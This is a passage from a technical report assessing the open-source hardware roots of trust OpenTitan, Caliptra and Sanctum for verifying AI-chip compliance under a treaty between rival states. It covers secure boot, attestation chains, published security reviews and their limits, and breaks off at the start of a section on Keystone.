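OpenTitan divides control of the chip between two roles. The Silicon Creator sets up the chip during manufacture and keeps this role for the chip's whole life. The Silicon Owner decides what software the chip runs, and the Owner can change. One company can hold both roles. The start-up sequence in OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* passes control from the Creator's code to the Owner's:

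1. When the power comes on, the hardware lets only the code in ROM run.
2. The ROM code looks for the next program, the ROM extension (ROM_EXT), which the Creator can update. The flash memory has two slots for it. The ROM code picks the copy with the higher security version and tries the other if the signature check fails.
3. The ROM code hashes the ROM_EXT and checks its signatures against the Creator's public keys. The factory has written these keys into one-time programmable memory.
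4. The ROM_EXT hashes the Owner's bootloader and checks its signature against the Owner's public keys.
5. The ROM_EXT prepares the keys and certificates for attestation. It then blocks writing to the Creator's part of the memory and starts the Owner's bootloader. The Owner controls every later stage.

If no valid copy turns up at any step, the chip does not start.

An attacker with physical access could try to make the chip skip one of these checks, so the code repeats important decisions. According to MacDonald and colleagues, the ROM_EXT also stores "true" and "false" as the hexadecimal values 739 and 1D4 instead of 1 and 0. These values differ in eight bits rather than one, so a single flipped bit cannot turn a refusal into an approval.

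The Creator can restrict its signature to particular chips, because the hash in step 3 may include the chip's identification number. This is useful for testing firmware on one machine. Under a treaty, it would also let a dishonest Creator sign a malicious ROM_EXT that runs on only one chip in the Prover's building. Inspectors who examined a random sample of other chips would not find it, and would have to rely on each chip's attestation instead.

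The public documents do not all describe the same chip. *Secure Boot* currently specifies ML-DSA, a signature method meant to resist quantum computers. According to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, Earl Grey instead uses SLH-DSA alongside conventional signatures. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* gives another method for the Owner's code. The project is already working on a second generation, with new memory technology, stronger post-quantum cryptography and an optional mode that uses CHERI protections planned. Two states would have to agree on the exact version of the code that went to the factory, because the latest published version may differ.

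### How the chip shows what it is running

Earl Grey's attestation follows a standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), in which each secret depends on the code that runs next. The key manager takes the current secret, mixes in a measurement (the hash of the next program) and produces a new secret:

new secret = KDF(current secret, measurement)

KDF is a key derivation function. If either input changes, it gives a completely different result, and nobody can work back from the new secret to the old one. If someone alters the bootloader, the chip ends up with different keys, which don't match the certificates for the old keys.

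*Secure Boot* describes three signing keys in the chain. The device's identity key is derived from a root key that the Creator put in the chip at the factory and from information about the chip, its ROM and its life-cycle state. The Creator's side issued a certificate for this key during manufacture. The second key depends on the hash of the ROM_EXT, and the identity key signs the second key's certificate. The third key depends on the hash of the Owner's bootloader and on the Owner's settings, and the second key signs the third key's certificate.

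A Verifier would start from the factory certificate and follow the chain, comparing the two hashes with the versions that both states had approved. If the Creator had secretly signed a different ROM_EXT for this chip, its hash would appear in the second certificate. The two hashes don't cover programs that the bootloader loads later. The Owner's code has to measure those, so both states would need to review the bootloader line by line.

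The certificate chain depends on secrets staying inside the chip, and the boot sequence protects them partly by erasing them. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* explains that the ROM_EXT cannot hide its secrets from the Owner's software once that software is running, so it must erase them first. To get a new certificate chain, the Owner's software writes a request to a small register that keeps its contents through a restart, and the chip restarts.

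Attestation cannot protect against the Creator, which, like any manufacturer, could certify fake chips. A Creator that kept a copy of a chip's root key could probably also recompute every key derived from it and sign false reports in that chip's name, without leaving a trace on the genuine chip.

### Changing the Owner

Ownership transfer lets a company sell a server without leaving its own keys in charge of the chip. *Ownership Transfer* sets out the procedure:

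1. The current Owner wipes its secrets and signs a command that unlocks the chip. The command contains a random number unique to this chip and this period of ownership, so nobody can reuse an old one. From now on the chip attests that it is unlocked.
2. The new Owner creates its keys and sends the public halves to the current Owner or to the Creator, who endorses them with a signature.
3. The chip restarts, and the ROM_EXT checks the endorsement. It generates a new random secret for the new Owner, so the new Owner's attestation identity differs from the old one.
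4. The chip boots the new Owner's code. Only when that succeeds does it disable the old Owner's keys and lock itself again.

| Private key | Holder | What a signature with it does |
|---|---|---|
| Creator's code-signing key | Creator | Approves the ROM_EXT |
| Factory certification key | Creator or its factory | Certifies that an identity key belongs to a genuine chip |
| Creator's endorsement key | Creator | Endorses a new Owner for an unlocked chip |
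| Owner's code-signing key | Owner | Approves the bootloader and later software |
| Unlock key | Owner | Releases the chip for transfer |
| Next-owner key | Owner | Endorses the next Owner |

The Creator can endorse a new Owner but cannot unlock a chip that the present Owner has locked, so the maker cannot simply take the chip back. However, the ROM_EXT enforces this rule, and the Creator signs the ROM_EXT. A new version could drop the rule, but somebody would have to load it onto the chip, and that would change the chip's attestation.

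If the Verifier were the Owner under a treaty, the Prover would host a chip that runs any software its rival signs. If the Prover were the Owner, it could load any software, but the certificates would reveal a bootloader that the Verifier had not approved. For a device that only reports, making the Prover the Owner looks easier to accept, because the Verifier needs only to see what software ran, not to control it. The manufacturer can also make chips with a permanent Owner, which would prevent a secret change of Owner during the treaty.

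OpenTitan has no equivalent of Petrie and Aarne's rule that *k* of *n* parties must approve each update. An Owner can register several signing keys, but they serve as alternatives or spares. Google considers it an advantage that ownership transfer helps companies move away from co-signing, since each Owner then controls its own updates. Two rival states would want to restore co-signing. They could rewrite the ROM_EXT to require several signatures, or they could divide one signing key into shares so that neither state can sign alone. Dividing the key would leave the chip unchanged, but it is much harder with hash-based methods such as SLH-DSA.

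The Creator's role is the more serious obstacle, but a company does not have to hold it. According to OpenTitan, the factory now writes the root public keys into each chip's one-time memory, so the maker can produce a batch in which a customer acts as the effective Creator. Two states could order such a batch and share the keys, but they would still have to supervise the factory while it loaded the keys.

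### What tests and reviews have found

Google reports that it runs more than 40,000 tests every night and that coverage is above 90% for both the individual blocks and the complete Earl Grey design. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests exercise. Functional coverage is the share of situations on the engineers' checklist that the tests have produced. High coverage makes ordinary mistakes less likely. It is weaker evidence against an attack that is missing from the checklist, and weaker still against a Trojan whose author knows the tests. A Verifier should ask which lines the tests never reached, since a circuit that waits for a secret trigger might be among them.

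These tests also don't show whether the chip resists fault injection, because they run on circuits that work normally. Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues (2022) examined this in *SYNFI* before the chip went into production. They analysed the netlist that synthesis software produces from the RTL, because the software removes circuitry that looks redundant and protection against faults consists largely of redundant circuitry. A protection in the published RTL can therefore be missing from the chip.

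Their tool extracts part of the netlist and makes two copies. In one copy, it changes the behaviour of one or more logic gates, as a fault would. A solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula) then looks for a fault that changes the output without raising an alarm. The tool can try faults at every gate in the selected circuit, which would take far too long with a laser on a real chip.

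The encryption engine had no protection against faults at that time, and a single fault in any of several control circuits was enough to break its security. The researchers designed protections, checked them with the same tool and contributed them to OpenTitan. For the life-cycle controller, they found no way within their fault model to push a production chip into its debug state without an alarm. The lockstep core caught faults in the program counter, which tracks the next instruction. These results cover only the selected circuits and the kinds of fault that the researchers specified.

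Fraunhofer AISEC tested both engineering samples and production chips, assuming a very capable attacker who has physical possession of the chip. Its staff opened the packages with chemical etching and precise milling, and located the security-critical areas by the faint light that working transistors give off. They then tested the Ibex core, the memory and the cryptographic engines for side-channel leaks and for resistance to faults caused by lasers and electromagnetic pulses. The test software is public, so other laboratories can repeat or extend the measurements.

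The results are much less public. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports "several hardening measures" for future chips but does not list them. Neither that announcement nor the longer account of the tests gives the number of measurements an attack would need, the attacks that succeeded, or the weaknesses that remain in chips already sold. A manufacturer has good reason to withhold such details, but a state that relied on the chip would have to see the full report or pay for its own tests.

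The institute was also not a complete outsider, because it worked with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton. It has since joined the project as its security testing partner. Its laboratory site is certified at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, but this certificate does not cover the chip. lowRISC says OpenTitan is designed to meet the requirements of such schemes, but warns that certifying a product takes considerable further effort.

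The most recent review suggests that the published code still contains mistakes. MacDonald and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google during the research, used AI agents to search OpenTitan for security bugs. Some agents looked for problems, others tried to refute them, and another wrote tests to demonstrate those that were not refuted. The project's maintainers confirmed five previously unknown security-relevant bugs in Earl Grey's top-level RTL and three in the ROM_EXT. They rejected none of the findings that had passed the agents' review.

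"Security-relevant" bugs here include missing protections that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access. The researchers demonstrated the RTL bugs only in simulations of single modules, and they are withholding the details until the maintainers have fixed the bugs. It is therefore unknown how serious the bugs are or whether Nuvoton's chips contain them. If they do, the RTL bugs cannot be fixed in those chips, but the Creator can fix the ROM_EXT with an update.

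The two scans cost about $146 and $47. Because the code is open, either state could run the same search on the whole design before agreeing to use it. But a state that finds a bug could also keep it secret and use it later. One scan is unlikely to find everything. When MacDonald and colleagues scanned Caliptra's firmware five times, 16 of the 25 distinct issues each turned up in only one scan.

### The parts that are not open

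In December 2020 Google compared OpenTitan to the Linux kernel, which is not a complete operating system until someone adds the rest. The rest of the chip is mostly private. lowRISC says that a company building a chip from the design also needs:

- analog circuits, including the source of physical noise for random numbers and the sensors that watch the chip's operating conditions;
- memories and power circuits from the foundry;
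- software from the chip's vendor.

The standard cells are also private. Nasahl and colleagues had to use a commercial cell library and OpenTitan's internal, proprietary design process to obtain the netlist closest to the real chip, although they also tested one they made with open-source tools. Google's list of what the partners publish includes RTL, test code, integration guidelines and reference firmware, but not the production netlist or the layout.

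The closed noise source is a particular worry because the strength of the chip's random keys depends on it. Earl Grey's digital circuits run health checks on the noise, which should catch a broken source but would not catch a rigged one whose output only its builder can predict, since that output can pass any statistical test. The two states could reduce this risk by having the chip mix in random numbers from each of them, much as Cankaya and colleagues' gateway does for packet headers.

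The closed memories hold the ROM code and the public keys used to verify signatures, so an inspector who has read all the ROM code still needs a way to confirm that the manufactured memory contains it. The closed sensors help detect physical attacks, but a blind spot known only to a sensor's designer would undermine protections that look sound in the RTL.

Nuvoton and its suppliers could show the missing files to inspectors from both states under a confidentiality agreement. This might be enough for a treaty, though it would give up the advantage of letting anyone inspect the design. Another option is to load the open RTL onto an FPGA, which lowRISC recommends as one of the easiest ways to start working with OpenTitan. The FPGA would replace the private cells and layout, but its maker would supply the memories and power circuits, so the states would have to trust that company instead.

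### How much data the chip can handle

Earl Grey's processor runs at 100 megahertz, according to its datasheet. If its 32-bit core read one four-byte word every clock cycle, it would take in 0.4 gigabytes a second. A network card for an AI accelerator can carry 100 gigabytes a second, 250 times as much.

The true gap is wider, because a core that spends every tick reading has no time left to process the data. The OpenTitan project has also found that on CoreMark, a standard test of small processors, the core scores about a tenth below what it could reach with better-placed data and compiler settings. Getting data into the chip is slower still. Its USB port runs at 12 megabits a second, which the USB standard calls "full speed". Even a serial port that moved four bits on every tick of a 100-megahertz clock would deliver only 50 megabytes a second, 1/2,000 of the network card's rate.

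The hardware engines hash data far faster than software and free the core for other work, but they would still be too slow for the traffic on the card. SHA-256, a common hash function, processes data in 64-byte blocks and takes 64 rounds for each. A compact circuit that does one round per tick would therefore handle at most one byte per tick, or 0.1 gigabytes a second at Earl Grey's clock speed, which is a thousandth of the card's traffic. A Darjeeling block could run faster, and OpenTitan gives 1 gigahertz as an example. At that speed, its core would still read at most 4 gigabytes a second, a twenty-fifth of the traffic.

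By hashing a random sample of packets, a slow chip could probably catch the theft of a whole model, but it could easily miss a short message. Suppose the chip hashes one packet in a thousand, and the Prover sends packets that an auditor would recognise as forbidden. After 3,200 such packets, the chance that the chip has hashed at least one is 96%, as with Cankaya and colleagues' sampled records. At 1,500 bytes each, those packets would total about 4.8 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a one-terabyte model. Another component would have to see all the traffic, choose the packets unpredictably and pass them to the chip, and the Verifier would have to trust that component too.

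It would be more natural for the chip to hold the keys and leave the heavy computation to other circuits. A fast hashing engine beside the data path could produce one 32-byte hash for each megabyte of traffic. At 100 gigabytes a second, that is 100,000 hashes, or 3.2 megabytes, every second, which the chip's hashing circuit could handle. The chip could combine them into a single hash and sign it. This resembles Petrie and Aarne's suggestion of a small processor that controls a separate engine. The states would then have to audit the engine too, and neither OpenTitan's published design nor its testing record covers an engine that fast.

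### The six questions

1. Is the whole design public? The RTL, the tests and the firmware are, but the layout, the analog circuits and the memories are not. The project had about 500,000 lines of hardware code in early 2025, by Google's count, which is a lot for inspectors to read with hostile intent in mind. lowRISC also reserves some documentation for paying members.

2. Can anyone show that the chip matches the design? Not from the public files, because there is no public layout to compare with a scan of the silicon. lowRISC notes that the chips are not for sale on the open market. An inspector could get some by buying Chromebooks, but this would say little about a separate batch made for a treaty.

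3. Who holds the keys? For the chips on sale, a commercial Creator keeps the power to certify devices and replace the ROM_EXT. A special batch could give that power to the two states jointly, with changes to the signing process that nobody has yet tested for this purpose.

4. Does it withstand the party that owns the machine? It has more protection against physical attack than most chips of its size, and an outside laboratory has tested production samples. But the results are unpublished, and the datasheet lists no tamper-detecting mesh or backup battery. The chip would need a protective casing and regular inspections.

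5. Can it see the relevant data and keep up? It can check a server's start-up. One of its serial ports has a pass-through mode, which lets the chip sit between the server and the flash memory that holds the server's firmware. It cannot follow the traffic of an AI accelerator without much faster hardware beside it.

6. Would both states accept it? American, European and Taiwanese organisations dominate the partner list, and it includes no company from mainland China. Beijing would have obvious reasons to distrust a chip that a Taiwanese firm makes for Google, although the public RTL would let it commission its own version. Each state could then put a chip of its own in the device, and a report would count only if both chips had signed it. Neither could forge a report alone, but either could stop the reports by switching its chip off, and either chip could leak what it saw.

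## Caliptra: an open-source root of trust built into data-centre chips

Caliptra is an open-source block of circuitry and firmware that chip companies can build into their own processors. It gives the larger chip (the host) a device key, records the firmware the host loads, and signs that record. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending either OpenTitan or Caliptra into the processor that guards an AI accelerator. Unlike OpenTitan's Earl Grey, which is a separate chip, Caliptra exists only as part of another chip, so in an AI accelerator it would sit inside the chip the Verifier distrusts.

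### Who makes it and which chips contain it

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra and announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs. That December the project joined CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation consortium for open hardware (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* described Caliptra as a reusable block for processors, graphics chips and accelerators. Anyone can contribute code or build the block into a chip. But the four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to the project's slides (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025).

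Caliptra's founders buy chips as well as design them. *Caliptra*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter article from around the time of the launch, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require the root of trust in every computing, networking and storage-controller chip they bought for their data centres.

It is hard to tell how widely chip makers have adopted Caliptra. The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen cites a 2024 AMD post about integrating it into the company's product line. Axiado has built Caliptra into a server-management chip and shown it working with platforms based on AMD's Genoa and Turin server processors. The analyst firm ABI Research wrote after the October 2025 release that cloud companies were increasingly embedding Caliptra, though chip makers had not yet announced individual product lines. MacDonald and colleagues list Caliptra among the roots of trust now in production but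 don't name a chip that uses it.

No company appears to have confirmed that an AI accelerator on sale contains Caliptra. AMD (2026) advertises secure boot, encrypted links between chips and "hardware-based protections" for its Instinct MI400 accelerators. That description would fit a chip with Caliptra or one with a private AMD design.

### From a factory secret to a signed report

The project's specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes how the block works:

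1. In the factory, a machine burns a random number, the seed, into one-time fuses. The fuses hold it in encrypted form, and the key that decrypts it is part of the chip's circuitry. The seed can come from the chip's own random-number generator, from an outside machine or from a mixture of the two.
2. At power-on, the hardware decrypts the seed, derives the device's identity from it and wipes the decrypted copy. Software can ask for signatures but cannot read the device key. During manufacture, the vendor signs a certificate for the public half.
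3. Caliptra's read-only code checks Caliptra's own firmware, which needs signatures from both the vendor and the chip's owner. It then hashes the firmware and starts it.
4. The host's start-up code hashes each piece of the host's firmware and sends the hash to Caliptra before running that piece. Caliptra can store eight of these hashes before its main firmware is running. If the host sends more, the chip must switch attestation off until the next full restart.
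5. The Verifier sends a random number, and Caliptra signs it with a key whose certificate lists the hashes. Further certificates link this key to the vendor.

After start-up, Caliptra's processor sits idle until the host sends it a request.

The specification also covers firmware that changes while the machine is running. Suppose the Prover starts with version A of Caliptra's firmware, switches to version B, which has a known security flaw, and then moves to version C. A record of the current firmware would show only C. Caliptra therefore also keeps a cumulative register, which it updates with every change:

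new value = hash(old value, measurement)

The sequence of versions A, B, C gives a different register value from A, C, and version B cannot change the register to erase its own entry. The host keeps the full log, which needs no protection because a Verifier who replays an altered log gets a value that does not match the register. But the register covers only the time since the last full restart, so a Prover could clear the evidence by switching the chip off. The Verifier would have to ask for reports often enough to notice this.

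The design also offers some protection against a vendor that kept a copy of the seed. After delivery, the owner can burn up to two 16-byte random values into the chip, and Caliptra derives a second identity key from the factory secret and these values. Someone who has only the factory secret cannot derive the new key. However, the only built-in evidence that the new key is genuine is a signature made with the old one, which that person may already be able to forge. Inspectors from both states would therefore have to be present when the owner adds the values, record the new public key on the spot and make sure that nobody keeps a copy of the values.

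### What version 2.1 adds

CHIPS Alliance released the RTL for version 2.1 in October 2025. It includes a new version of Adams Bridge, a circuit for cryptography meant to resist quantum computers, that handles ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, as well as ML-DSA signatures. Each certificate carries both a conventional elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA signature. If the Verifier checks both, a forger would have to break both methods.

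The additions make the block harder to audit. Microsoft (2025) gives sizes of 521,368 for Adams Bridge and 117,796 for Caliptra's main processor, apparently counted in logic gates. Version 2.1 also adds a key manager for storage drives, which a treaty device would have little use for. Microsoft developed the key manager with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm.

"Subsystem mode", introduced in the 2.x versions, is the most important change for verification. In the older passive mode, the host hashes its own firmware and sends Caliptra the result. In subsystem mode, the firmware for the chip's control processor passes through Caliptra, which checks it, loads it into the control processor's memory and starts that processor. The control processor then fetches the rest of the chip's firmware and requests Caliptra's approval for each piece. Caliptra therefore no longer has to rely on the host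 to report what firmware is running, at least for the control processor.

### The decoy problem

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for verifying rules on AI training, recommended that designers of AI chips use open-source roots of trust, so that Verifiers who do not trust the designers can check for backdoors. It cited OpenTitan and the commitment by Caliptra's founders to adopt the Caliptra block. Baker and colleagues respond in a footnote that the Verifier would also have to confirm that the root of trust is part of how the chip works and not a decoy.

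The Caliptra specification leaves this gap open. It lists a host chip that sends manipulated measurements as a threat, but leaves the space for a countermeasure blank. It also treats building the block into a particular chip as out of scope.

Suppose a treaty requires every accelerator to run firmware image A, which counts the chip's operations and writes them to a log. A dishonest maker writes start-up code that reads image A, hashes it and sends the hash to Caliptra, then loads and runs image B, which counts nothing, from a hidden part of the same memory. When the Verifier sends a random number, the chip returns a report with a valid signature, a genuine certificate and the correct hash for image A. If the Verifier dissects the chip and compares the Caliptra block with the public RTL, they match. Both checks pass even though the accelerator is running image B, because Caliptra accurately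 reported the hash it received.

Subsystem mode would block this trick because Caliptra itself handles the control processor's firmware. The maker could instead add a second small processor, unknown to Caliptra, that can also start the accelerator's arithmetic units. The control processor would run image A and log every job it started, but the hidden processor's jobs would not appear in any log.

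This requires the maker's cooperation, which is quite likely between rival states. An American Verifier would probably be checking Chinese accelerators in China, and a Chinese Verifier would be checking American ones, so neither could rely on the maker's assurances.

### What evidence would settle it

The Verifier needs to show that the accelerator cannot compute unless Caliptra has approved the firmware that controls it. Four kinds of evidence are relevant to this.

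The maker would disclose the design files for the chip's control logic, list every processor on the chip, and show what starts each one, what can write to its program memory and what can send work to the arithmetic units. The Verifier would look for any route that avoids Caliptra. This means disclosing far more than the Caliptra block alone, though not the details of the arithmetic units. Baker and colleagues suggest that such disclosures may be less damaging than they seem, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. Petrie and colleagues would encourage Nvidia to open its GPU System Processor, a controller already built into its accelerators. Opening this processor would help more than adding another open block, because the accelerator already relies on it.

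**Scans of finished chips.** Design files describe only what the maker says it built, so inspectors would have to take apart a random sample of chips, follow the wires that start each processor, and check that no undeclared processor can start the arithmetic units. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by scanning only certain parts of a chip, such as a known security module. These parts can be much smaller than the whole chip. CHIPS Alliance gives the size of Adams Bridge as about 0.11 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre process, while a large AI accelerator covers several hundred square millimetres. A partial scan might find a backdoor in the module, but it cannot rule out that the module is a decoy, because that evidence is in the wiring outside it.

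**Attempts to run the chip without approval.** Inspectors could pick accelerators at random, change one byte of the firmware and see whether the chips still compute. This test takes little effort and would immediately expose a crude decoy. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because hidden logic may still let a chip run unapproved firmware when it receives a secret trigger.

**Secrets that only Caliptra holds.** In subsystem mode, Caliptra can release keys and decrypt the host's firmware. If the keys for the encrypted links between accelerators came only from Caliptra, a single accelerator that bypassed it could not exchange data with accelerators that used it. But if every chip in the Prover's cluster had the same hidden logic, they could exchange data with each other without the keys.

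Hidden logic of this kind would probably survive the last two tests, so a Verifier facing a capable state would need both the design files and the scans. According to Thales, which sells security products to chip makers, the project has an audit process for companies that want to use the Caliptra trademark. That audit might be a good starting point for collecting this evidence, but a state would want its own inspectors to see the evidence.

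### Security reviews

The security consultancy NCC Group (2023) published a review of Caliptra's public code. Its testers consulted the RTL when they needed to understand the hardware, but the RTL was not formally in scope, and they did not review any manufactured chip. The project's 2025 slides also mention an audit of the RTL, read-only code and firmware under the Open Compute Project's review scheme.

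Outside researchers have recovered secret keys from Adams Bridge, Caliptra's post-quantum circuit. In *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA in Post-Quantum Root of Trust*, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh attacked a late-2024 version running on an FPGA, using about 10,000 recordings of its power use. In this type of attack, called correlation power analysis, the attacker guesses a small part of the key, predicts how power use would vary if the guess were right, and keeps the guess that best fits the recordings. The developers have since added countermeasures and reported that tests with up to a million recordings found no simple (first-order) leakage in the critical circuits. A state that owned the machine could collect far more than 10,000 recordings, so the attack matters for any chip built from the older code.

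The best account of the firmware comes from MacDonald and colleagues, who reviewed every change to Caliptra's core firmware between the 2.1.0 release in March 2026 and late October. They found fixes for 34 security-relevant bugs that the release contained. Five had public vulnerability numbers, 22 were other security bugs, and seven were missing protections. Many were failures to check who had sent a request. In one case, the firmware accepted certain commands without checking the sender's privileges or the memory address supplied, so an unprivileged program could have used Caliptra to read or write memory it should not have reached.

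Their AI tool looked for the same 34 bugs without seeing the fixes and found only 17, even with its stronger model. Bug counts like these also depend on judgement. When more than one Caliptra maintainer assessed the same new finding, they agreed only about half the time, mainly because one of them gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own.

### The six questions, for a built-in block and a separate chip

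1. Is the whole design public? Caliptra's RTL, read-only code and firmware are, and the project expects companies to use them unmodified. The host chip is not. One detail must also differ from the public version, because the key that decrypts the seed is in the circuitry and has to stay secret. Earl Grey has private parts too, but they belong to a small chip with one job.

2. Can anyone show that the chip matches the design? With Caliptra, inspectors would have to destroy a whole accelerator, and they would have to rule out a decoy as well. They could take apart a separate security chip for far less. Even then they would need to trace how it connects to the server, but they could do much of that on the circuit board, where the wires are easier to see.

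3. Who holds the keys? Both the vendor and the owner must sign Caliptra's firmware, which is closer to the joint control that two states would want than OpenTitan's arrangement. If the Verifier held the owner's key, neither the vendor nor the Prover could change that firmware alone. This works best if the host has the owner's key burnt into its fuses. Otherwise the key arrives with the firmware, and the Verifier has to check in each report that it is the right one.

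4. Does it withstand the party that owns the machine? A built-in block has a real advantage here. The specification notes that a reasonably skilled attacker can defeat a separate root of trust by placing a device on the wire between it and the firmware memory. Tampering with connections inside a chip is much harder. But Caliptra's designers do not try to protect against anyone who opens the chip's package, and a state could do that.

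5. Can it see the relevant data and keep up? It sees the firmware at start-up and after updates, and nothing in the specification requires it to handle the accelerator's data traffic. It could sign a log that the accelerator's own firmware keeps, provided that firmware is the one it measured. A separate chip of similar size has the same limit, and a slower connection to the accelerator.

6. Would both states accept it? The four companies that control the design are all American. A Chinese company could build the public block into its own accelerators, but that would leave an American Verifier with the same decoy problem. And nobody can add Caliptra to accelerators already in data centres, as they could a separate chip.

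## Sanctum and Keystone: open enclave designs for RISC-V processors

OpenTitan and Caliptra can show which software a server loaded, but neither protects a program while it runs there. A Verifier that wants to run its own checking program in the Prover's data centre needs an enclave to keep the Prover's operating system out. Sanctum, from MIT, and Keystone, from the University of California, Berkeley, are research designs for enclaves on RISC-V processors, and anyone can read their code.

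Both designs respond to SGX, Intel's enclave technology. *Sanctum* (Costan, Lebedev and Devadas, 2016) objects that the public documentation leaves out so much that only Intel can judge whether SGX is secure. It also objects that Intel excluded side channels, even those that software alone can exploit, from the attacks that SGX should resist.

### How software can spy on an enclave

Blocking direct reads of an enclave's memory isn't enough, because software can learn a lot from how another program uses the shared parts of a processor. The most important of these is the last-level cache, a fast store of recently used data that serves all the cores. An attacker can fill part of the cache with its own data, wait, and time how long the data takes to read back. A slow read means another program has pushed the data out, and so has used memory that maps to the same part of the cache. If the other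 program reads memory at addresses that depend on a secret key, enough of these timings reveal the key. Costan and colleagues cite timing attacks that recovered keys for several standard encryption methods, and another that ran as JavaScript on a web page.

A cruder method uses the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into locations in physical memory. The operating system normally maintains these tables, so a hostile operating system can make translations fail and log each page the program tries to access.

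On the Prover's server, these methods threaten the key that signs the enclave's reports and whatever the Verifier brings to the machine, such as secret test questions.

### How Sanctum isolates an enclave

Sanctum's security monitor runs in machine mode, the highest privilege level on a RISC-V processor. The operating system still decides how much memory each enclave gets, but the monitor checks every decision before it takes effect.

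To enforce those decisions, Sanctum adds a small circuit beside the page walker, the part of the processor that looks up page tables. The circuit holds a list of the memory regions that the running software may use. If a page table entry points anywhere else, the circuit marks it as invalid, and the processor raises an error instead of fetching the data. Each enclave keeps its page tables in its own memory, so the operating system cannot watch which pages the enclave uses. Network cards and other devices can also read memory directly, and attackers used a network card to do this against an earlier Intel technology. Sanctum's memory controller therefore drops any device transfer outside an approved range.

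Sanctum divides the shared cache by page colouring, which relies on the fact that data's address determines which part of the cache can hold it. Costan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy computer that has 256 kilobytes of memory in 4-kilobyte pages. Nine bits of each address select one of 512 sets in the cache, and the operating system controls three of those bits when it chooses a page. These three bits divide the memory into eight regions, and data from different regions can never share a set. The monitor gives each region a single owner. An attacker can still fill and time its own sets, but the enclave never uses them.

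Each region in the toy computer consists of separate 4-kilobyte strips spread across memory, which is awkward for devices that need long unbroken stretches. Sanctum fixes this with a circuit that rotates the bits of the page number before the address reaches the cache. Rotating the bits by three places makes every region one continuous 32-kilobyte block.

Each core also has its own small caches and a list of recent address translations. The monitor clears all of these whenever the core switches between an enclave and other code. If an interrupt arrives while an enclave is running, the monitor saves the core's registers, sets them to zero and only then lets the operating system respond. Before a region changes owner, the monitor checks that every core that might still hold an old translation has discarded it.

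The monitor does not get a private part of the cache, so a hostile operating system can observe how it uses memory. Costan and colleagues therefore designed the monitor so that it never computes with a secret key after start-up and never reads an enclave's data. A signing enclave produces the signatures for attestation. The monitor copies the key to this enclave, and the timing of the copy does not depend on the key.

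Sanctum's monitor has fewer than 5,000 lines of C++, while Linux had about 17 million lines of code when Costan and colleagues wrote their paper. They note that formally verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 9,000 lines, took 20 person-years. At that rate, proving the monitor correct would take about 11 person-years, which two governments could easily fund.

### What the isolation costs

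Costan and colleagues estimate that Sanctum adds 0.78% more logic gates and 1.9% more flip-flops (one-bit storage circuits) to each core, and similar percentages to the circuitry around the cores. These figures leave out the last-level cache, which Sanctum does not change and which usually takes up about half the chip.

Costan and colleagues measured Sanctum's speed in simulation, on a four-core RISC-V processor with caches like those of an Intel server chip. Most memory-heavy programs ran less than 3% slower in an enclave with a quarter of the last-level cache. Two programs that depend on a large cache slowed down more, and one of them ran 23% slower with only an eighth of the cache. In another version of the paper, they report an average slowdown of 2.7%, a worst case of 15.1% and a 2% increase in core area. The simulations left the other cores idle and assumed unlimited memory bandwidth,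 so they are weak evidence of performance on a busy server.

### A key that the manufacturer never sees

Sanctum's attestation starts with a program in read-only memory that hashes the monitor, creates a key pair for it, and signs the monitor's hash and public key with the processor's private key. The program then locks the processor's key until the next restart, so a malicious monitor cannot use it to impersonate an honest one. The manufacturer certifies the processor's key.

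If the manufacturer also chose the processor's key, it could keep a copy. Lebedev, Hogan and Devadas (2018), in *Secure Boot and Remote Attestation in the Sanctum Processor*, avoid this with a physically unclonable function, the same idea that Petrie and Aarne suggest for tamper-detecting casings. The chip contains ring oscillators, loops of logic gates that run at slightly different speeds because no two chips are manufactured exactly alike. Software in the read-only memory turns these differences into a key pair. The readings vary a little each time, so the software also corrects errors to produce the same key.

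Each time it starts, the processor regenerates the private key, signs the software it is about to load, and destroys the key. The chip therefore needs no protected storage for secrets, and someone who steals it while the power is off finds no stored key. Lebedev and colleagues built the design on an FPGA.

The threat model treats the manufacturer as honest but curious, meaning that it builds the chip to the specification and adds no backdoors but tries to learn the keys. Hiding the keys from such a manufacturer would close a gap in OpenTitan, whose Creator could keep a copy of each root key. Under a treaty, inspectors would then have to guard only the signing of public keys, not the loading of secrets. The assumption of honesty is harder to accept, since a manufacturer under a rival government's control could still certify fake chips or rig the oscillators.

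### Proofs, and a faster processor

*A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) defines an idealised enclave platform and an adversary whose abilities can be varied. It gives machine-checked proofs that the platform keeps an enclave's data confidential, keeps its execution intact and measures its code correctly. It also proves that models of SGX and Sanctum behave like the ideal platform, each against a particular version of the adversary. These proofs rule out many errors in the rules for creating and running enclaves, but because they concern models, they cannot show that the monitor's code is correct or that the manufactured chip matches its design.

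Sanctum's prototype uses a simple core that executes instructions in order. Fast processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces can remain in the caches, and attackers have used them to read secrets. In *MI6* (2018), Bourgeat, Lebedev and colleagues extend Sanctum's isolation to a processor that runs instructions early in this way. They add a purge instruction that clears the core's internal state whenever an enclave starts or stops running. Their threat model includes a hostile operating system and every software attack then considered practical. When they emulated the processor on FPGAs, protected programs ran 16.4% slower on average. That is a moderate slowdown for a checking program, though a data-centre operator would not want it on all its work.

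### Keystone: enclaves on standard hardware

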